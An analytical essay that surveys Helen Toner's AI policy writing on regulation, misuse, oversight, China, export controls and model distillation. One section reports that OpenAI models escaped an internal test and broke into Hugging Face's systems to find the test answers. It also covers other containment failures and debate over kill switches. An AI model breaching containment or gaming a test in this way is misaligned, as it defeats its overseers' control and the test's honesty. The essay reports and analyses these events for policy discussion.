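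Much of the Senate list had appeared three weeks earlier in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024), which Toner wrote with her CSET colleague Zachary Arnold for the website Lawfare. They addressed two groups that favour regulation but spend much of their energy attacking each other. "Doomers" fear that future AI will cause a catastrophe, while "ethicists" worry about harm that AI is already doing, for example through surveillance or the poor working conditions of data labourers. Arnold and Toner argued that the feud was helping technology lobbyists, and they looked for measures that each group could support for its own reasons. A public record of AI incidents, for instance, would document present harm for the ethicists and show the doomers how more powerful systems might fail. Toner added on a Lawfare podcast that policymakers had received conflicting advice from experts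 because of the feud.

The two groups have some common ground, but a testing agency with a small budget would still have to choose between studying discrimination in hiring and studying whether models help people make weapons. Both groups need the agency to exist first, though, which is enough reason for an alliance.

States have adopted parts of this programme. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but it does not require independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

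Congress has done much less. In a 2026 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no concrete federal action on transparency or auditing, although people on both sides of the debate about AI risk support both. The Commerce Department's reporting rules depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, which shows why Toner had wanted the rules in a statute.

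### The case against nonproliferation

Disclosure can show a government what AI is able to do, but it does not stop a terrorist from using it. Toner took up that problem in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a newsletter post from April 2025. She begins with four premises that she accepts:

1. AI is becoming more capable, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to carry out massively harmful attacks, such as releasing a new biological weapon or hacking critical infrastructure.
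3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
4. Society cannot yet reliably stop them, and a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people.

Toner thinks strict nonproliferation is probably not the only answer to AI misuse, though many people in AI safety conclude that it is. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands by restricting chips, model weights and access.

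Toner draws the opposing case from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to uranium, since states that secured uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Even rival states, they argue, share an interest in keeping terrorists away from dangerous AI. They propose that governments track high-end chips, stop smugglers, and prevent the theft of the most advanced models' weights. AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

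Toner's objection is that although the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, the cost of matching a given level of ability falls fast once a developer has reached it. She says that what once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how close companies are to AGI has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters. Stopping novices from getting AI's help to make smallpox is a fixed-capability target, which requires the government to restrict that level of ability permanently, even as more and more people can afford it.

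Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains tiny amounts of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. She thinks AI is developing in this way, although nuclear technology has not.

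Toner does not oppose chip tracking, security or safeguards as such. Export controls cannot keep eight chips out of somebody's basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation agree with her more than they seem to. When she presses them, they often say that they want a delay of only a year or two, and that they fear an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism. They talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, which makes them appear to want permanent controls. She excludes Hendrycks and his co-authors from this group because they say openly that they want to keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely.

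### Adaptation buffers

Toner's alternative is for society to use what she calls an adaptation buffer to make attacks harder and less damaging. The buffer is the limited time between when people see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. Governments could help power and water companies rework their cybersecurity, pay for defensive software that uses the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To protect against disease, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks better, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these ideas only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. By April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

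There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies and governments can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by waiting to release a model's weights. Researchers can also learn to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

In a hypothetical example, a capability first costs $100 million to develop, and attackers can afford it once the price reaches $1 million. That hundredfold fall takes about 4.2 years if the price drops by a factor of three each year, and two years if it drops by a factor of ten.

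If researchers see the capability coming a year before anyone builds it, the buffer grows by a year however fast prices fall. That lengthens it by about a quarter when prices fall threefold a year (from 4.2 years to 5.2) and by half when they fall tenfold (from two years to three). If the government instead makes chips so hard to get that attackers can afford only a tenth as much computing power, the buffer grows by 2.1 years when prices fall threefold a year but by only one year when they fall tenfold. Such restrictions therefore add less time the faster AI advances.

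However, the example leaves out the most common shortcut, which is to avoid paying for training by using a good enough model that someone else has published. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

A few months may be enough for a large software company to find and fix flaws in its own products, but it is far too short to modernise the computers of thousands of hospitals and small utilities, or to build vaccine factories. Defenders may have more time against biological attacks than against hacking, because a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But most of the slow work would have to start before anyone has built the dangerous model, based on a forecast or because the work would be useful anyway. Toner's criticism of nonproliferation still holds, since a policy that can provide only a few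 months will not keep the public safe for long, but this problem makes her alternative look much weaker.

She does not claim that adaptation is certain to work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, without warning. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is less hopeful that adaptation would help with machines more capable than humans, because humanity has long experience of adapting to more powerful tools but none of living with such machines.

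### How much control is too much

Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar view from a more sceptical starting point. They oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention, and they identify three features that make a policy more extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
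- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers.

They do not rule out every such policy, but the more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification they want. Their main historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because criminals might use the technology. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also point out that programs that automatically find software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders used them to make software safer.

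That precedent is encouraging only where defenders act quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker, unlike a business, does not have to reorganise slowly around a new tool. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the federal government does badly, and that this weakness makes drastic action by the president more tempting.

The law professor Kate Klonick recounts in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. OpenAI delayed a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. In her post, Toner supports short delays of this kind because they give defenders time. But a delay that officials can impose without a new law or a clear end date could turn into the permanent control she opposes.

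*We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) explains why Toner distrusts such control. It uses a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between dynamists, who want a world of constant experiment and competition, even if it is messy, and stasists, who want stability and central control. Toner thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of all risk, since most of those she knows are neither. She thinks the better criticism is that some of their ideas are stasist.

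Her main example is a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a future invention would let small groups destroy civilisation, only constant worldwide surveillance could prevent it. She also criticises the assumption that it is better to have fewer leading AI projects, and a 2023 campaign to make companies get a licence before training frontier models. Toner took licensing seriously enough to help run two workshops on how it might work, where the conclusion was that it was not feasible at the time.

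Toner does not think AI would be safe if governments left it alone. AI could end dynamism too, if it helped a few people seize power or if people gradually lost control to machines. In her view, an inventive economy would not be dynamic if people had no say in it. But she would also consider it a failure to prevent a catastrophe by concentrating power. She prefers measures that let many people act on better information, such as transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits and open models.

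The essay leaves the hardest cases open. Toner wants "some precautionary friction" before companies release frontier models openly, but does not say how much or who should decide. She also concedes that if Bostrom's civilisation-destroying inventions exist, humanity is probably doomed. Someone who thinks such inventions are likely will not see that as a good reason to give up on control. Her stronger point is that most dangerous technologies probably would not destroy civilisation, and that how much harm they do depends on how well society has prepared.

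### Oversight inside AI companies

Most rules for AI apply when a company releases a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

A week later, Toner argued in the Fortune article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that governments were overlooking internal deployment. The White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before a major release, but a model can do harm long before it is released. She also wrote that the public knew of the break-in only because the two companies chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy would have made them tell even the government.

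California's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But its incident-reporting requirement mostly covers cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it probably did not apply here.

Toner compares AI companies to banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. In all of these, regulators oversee the work itself as well as the product. As a first step, companies could run their existing pre-release tests on their best internal models every quarter. Later, governments could require incident reports, set levels of protection based on a model's risk, or station examiners inside the companies, as they do at large banks.

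Klonick thinks people have learned the wrong lesson from the incident. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and security experts she quotes regard the escape as a failure of containment. She thinks OpenAI's claim that its models were so capable that they broke out also serves to advertise them, and encourages lawmakers to fix the wrong problem. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems. Klonick would prefer independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, mandatory incident reports, security standards, and liability for harm to others.

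Klonick's remedies are close to Toner's, but the two disagree about the cause. Toner says the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such incidents, whereas Klonick sees an ordinary company that cut corners. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. This makes it hard to blame one careless company, though the failures could also reflect carelessness across the industry.

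Klonick has the stronger argument on one practical point. The break-in happened during a test, so testing internal models every quarter could create more chances for an escape unless the companies first secure their test environments.

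## China, chips and the theft of models

A common objection to regulating American AI companies is that it would let China overtake them. Altman raised it in the Senate in May 2023, when he warned of slowing American industry so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress". Toner has followed Chinese AI closely since her time in Beijing, and her answer has changed as Chinese companies have improved.

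### How far behind China is

In June 2019 she testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (Air Force Times, 2019) quoted her suggestion that people think of AI as the "next wave of software improvements", with no clear point at which capable software becomes something wholly new.

Four years later, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered Altman's argument in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023). Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind America's, and the three thought press reports hid this. Forbes had praised WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model, for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and a model with more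 parameters is not necessarily better. Baidu, a Chinese search company, used only prerecorded examples when it launched its rival to ChatGPT.

They also thought that Chinese developers depended on American work, like a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and would probably slow down if American developers did. They found a similar dependence in hardware, with 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips.

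China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States did. Rules from January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" that their products spread, and a draft from that April would have made them verify that their training data was true. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's chatbots could not count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

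In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. By Toner's count, this was about three months after OpenAI released its first. In an interview recorded that September, she told 80,000 Hours that the earlier estimate of the gap, "two to three years", was "clearly not right anymore", and she put it at six to 12 months. She thought three months understated the gap because the first reasoning models used little compute and were the easiest to match. OpenAI had previewed a stronger one, o3, in December 2024, and nine months later she knew of no Chinese model that matched it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models.

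Toner stands by the article's conclusion that fear of China is no reason to leave AI unregulated. Its point about chips has held up best. Censorship did not stop DeepSeek, and the comparison with a cyclist is weaker now that Toner herself calls Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative". How much each rule slows companies down also matters more now that the lead is months rather than years. Companies can publish test results and report incidents without delaying their research much. A licensing system that held up every new model for six months could use up most of the lead.

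The shorter gap also complicates her position on open-weight models. She wants American companies to offer open models roughly as good as the best available, but to hold back their most advanced ones for perhaps six, 12 or 18 months of testing. If the best Chinese open models are only a few months behind the frontier, American companies cannot match them while holding back their own for a year.

### What export controls are for

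Governments use export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to other countries. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the case for controlling equipment is much more straightforward than the case for controlling chips, and that CSET's early research focused on equipment.

Toner assesses export controls by asking what the buyer would do instead. Banning the sale of American light bulbs would be pointless, because the buyer could get them from another country. But a single Dutch company makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the firms that supply chip-design software are mostly American. Without such tools, China struggles to build its own supply chain and continues to depend on American chips. Toner regrets that the argument over chips has drawn attention away from controls on these tools. Some of her colleagues question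 why officials have granted so many licences to sell the equipment.

Officials first justified the chip controls by citing military uses and human rights abuses. Toner finds that justification odd, because a drone carries a small chip and recognising faces or voices does not take a giant computing cluster. Officials later said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI. She thinks this makes the most sense, because building such AI requires huge numbers of the best chips.

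Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this aim to a belief that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, instead defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market.

These goals can conflict. If Nvidia sold 100,000 advanced chips to a Chinese company, the sale would be a failure to someone trying to keep China from building advanced AI, a success to Sacks, and of little importance to someone worried about drones. Until officials agree on what they want, no one can tell from sales figures whether the policy is working. Toner sees the same difficulty in a proposal to rent computing power to foreign customers rather than sell them chips. Renting would let the United States earn money and cut off dangerous users, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants China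 to have as little computing power as possible.

The main objection to chip controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by removing American competition. Toner treats this as a factual question and says she has not seen very good answers to it. She points out that Beijing had decided by 2015 that it could not rely on the United States, and that China's chip industry struggled despite enormous subsidies.

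She also warns against judging that industry by its announcements. Huawei used a front company to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make large numbers of advanced chips or chip components, in breach of the controls, and then presented the results as its own achievement. The performance of one chip is therefore weak evidence of how many China can make.

Her answer does not rule out that the controls sped up China's efforts. Her case for equipment controls supports a stronger reply. Extra customers help a Chinese chipmaker only if it can expand production, and it needs foreign machines to make more of the most advanced chips. If officials license those machines too freely, they also weaken the chip controls.

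### How Beijing regards advanced AI

In 2025 Toner spent five days in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Afterwards, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she explained why the American and Chinese governments were not discussing how to avoid a race to superintelligence. She said they did not agree on what the problem was or where their interests lay. At a discussion she recently attended at Chatham House, a London think tank, even the Chinese organisers disagreed on whether to talk only about superintelligence or about development more broadly.

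Eric Schmidt and others have argued that China is wisely concentrating on practical uses of AI while Americans chase AGI. Two of Toner's CSET colleagues, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, replied that China is doing both. Its "AI Plus" plan promotes AI in fields such as manufacturing and healthcare, but the government still emphasises AGI. The evidence is hard to interpret because the same Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or the more mundane general-purpose AI.

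Toner told 80,000 Hours that she had seen no evidence that China's leaders were pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as DeepSeek or the top American companies. She did not think the US government was doing so either, and said both governments might have good reasons for not doing so.

She therefore prefers to speak of competition rather than a race. A race has a finish line, and in AI that would be the first system able to improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Toner thinks such a finish line is possible but far from certain. If there is none, a small lead is worth less, and there is less reason to take risks to gain one.

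Toner gives China much of the blame for the lack of official talks. In 2015 Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing American companies' trade secrets, but the consensus is that the theft resumed within months. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who specialised in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI.

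### Supercomputers in the Gulf

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data centre project in the United Arab Emirates with partners including Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as part of a programme "rooted in democratic values". Toner criticised that description in a June 2025 newsletter post, *Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually*.

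She told 80,000 Hours why she objected. The country bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and restricts what the media can say about the royal family. A project there might still help democracy if it gave people freer access to information. But when a journalist asked whether ChatGPT would follow the country's limits on speech, an executive would not rule it out.

Toner does see an economic case for the deal. The United States has chips but slow permits and a strained electricity grid, while the Gulf has land and energy. If Americans fully controlled the site, as they would a military base, there might be few drawbacks. But if the ruling family could use the chips itself, the project would strengthen an autocracy. It might also help China. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had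 allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its missiles.

Companies defend such deals by saying that China would otherwise supply the chips. Toner makes a good case that China could not make the same offer. Press reports put the deal at hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips, and China was struggling to meet demand at home.

The Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh* raises the broader worry that if Washington turned the Gulf states away, China would quickly take its place. China could meet some of the demand without matching American chips. Toner says that many foreign governments mainly want help fitting AI into their services, which takes neither the best models nor huge amounts of compute. For the same reason, the United States could also compete for influence without building supercomputers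 for autocrats.

### What distillation gives the copier

China might also obtain American AI by stealing it. When 80,000 Hours asked whether the United States was on track to prevent China from taking its best models, Toner answered "No." Her best hope was that China would not bother to steal them if open models seemed nearly as good. She still wants better security, because it would stop weaker thieves such as terrorist groups. If China can probably steal a new model, Americans gain less by taking risks to build it first.

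On 22 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner focused on distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. Google distills its own large Gemini models to make the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash, and academics use the method in research. American companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

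*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning or remove errors from existing data. It can also grade the student model's work, which is useful for tasks where a simple automatic check is not enough, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

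Distillation lets a company speed up or skip parts of training, but the company still has to train its own model, with its own researchers and compute. A thief who wanted the original model would have to steal its weights, in a file that probably takes up several terabytes. The thief could then run or modify the model without repeating its training.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in early 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to CNAS, when Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Resellers help such companies hide by mixing the companies' prompts with those of ordinary customers.

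This is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but not that distillation explains their success. Remler and Hayum cite estimates that the exchanges with Claude came to 150–400 billion tokens (small units of text), and that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training R1, in which a model imitates good solutions. They say that each company's share of the exchanges would be larger than DeepSeek's figure "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to a single order of magnitude. The amount of text also doesn't show how much a model learned from it. Remler and Hayum acknowledge that measuring this would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data.

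Toner told the senators that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese companies kept up, and that American companies had other weaknesses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was found guilty in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies.

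Her testimony ended with seven recommendations. Five built on advice she had already given Congress about sharing information on threats, antitrust, staff vetting, cybersecurity and disclosure. This time she added that officials should process security clearances for company staff faster, that the Justice Department should issue guidance on cooperation against distillation, and that stricter vetting should not drive away foreign talent. She also endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and suggested that the government use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to make companies report through secure channels.

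Her other two recommendations were new. She wanted the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns and whether their government helps. She also warned policymakers not to target distillation at the expense of other priorities. She argued that filters strict enough to stop it would also block honest customers, and that the effort might take staff away from detecting Chinese hackers who use American models for cyberattacks. According to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing*, she considered antitrust guidance the best immediate remedy, because companies were wary of discussing their defences with one another.

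### Sanctions, chip sales and Hawley's doubt

Remler and Hayum also want antitrust guidance and more intelligence sharing, but they would go much further than Toner. They want the Commerce Department to put foreign resellers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. They also want the president to declare a national emergency so that he can bar American companies from providing AI services to named Chinese developers. If those developers continued to distil American models, the Treasury would cut them off from the American financial system.

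CNAS argues that the United States cannot wait for complete information, because each new generation of American models gives Chinese developers more to copy. Toner's approach fits the evidence better. Sharing information about attacks would be useful even if distillation turned out to matter little. Sanctions on China's main AI companies would do serious diplomatic harm, and nobody knows how much progress they would prevent. The CNAS plan is stronger where it targets resellers of fraudulent accounts, since selling them is probably already a crime.

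Coefficient Giving, which under its old name gave CSET its founding grant, also supported the CNAS report. In this case it backed researchers who reached different conclusions.

At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin asked Toner about President Trump's decision to let China buy advanced Nvidia chips if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2026), Durbin's office quotes her reply that controlling compute is "really the best lever we have in AI competition with China". She was encouraged that China had bought only a small number of chips. Another witness, the law professor Mark Cohen, said that selling the chips sounded highly problematic but that refusing might be worse.

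Senator Josh Hawley questioned whether the government should help AI companies at all. He asked what good it would do to beat China if the companies put millions of Americans out of work and took everyone's data. According to CSET (2026), Toner told him that it was very important for the American AI sector to stay ahead, but that as things stood, AI itself would win any race between the two countries. She doubted some of the companies' timelines, but thought it very possible that within ten years they would reach their goal of building AI that outperforms human workers.

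Hawley's doubt is a good reason to attach conditions to government help, but not to leave models unprotected. Thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and the public would then face the same technology with even less control over it. In her testimony, Toner supported both security and disclosure, and warned that companies must not use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

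### The government's response

The day after the hearing, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to CNAS, the memorandum set out plans to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable. On the day of the hearing, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill that would authorise sanctions on those responsible.

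In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding noted that Chinese researchers could legally rent advanced American chips from cloud companies even when export controls stopped them from buying the chips. In June 2026 CNAS reported that the Commerce Department still did not count cloud computing, or answering a customer's prompts online, among the items its export rules control.

Remler and Hayum therefore urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate both. The act would strengthen control over compute, which Toner considers the best lever. It could also help against distillation, because a developer has to send prompts to an American model to copy its answers.
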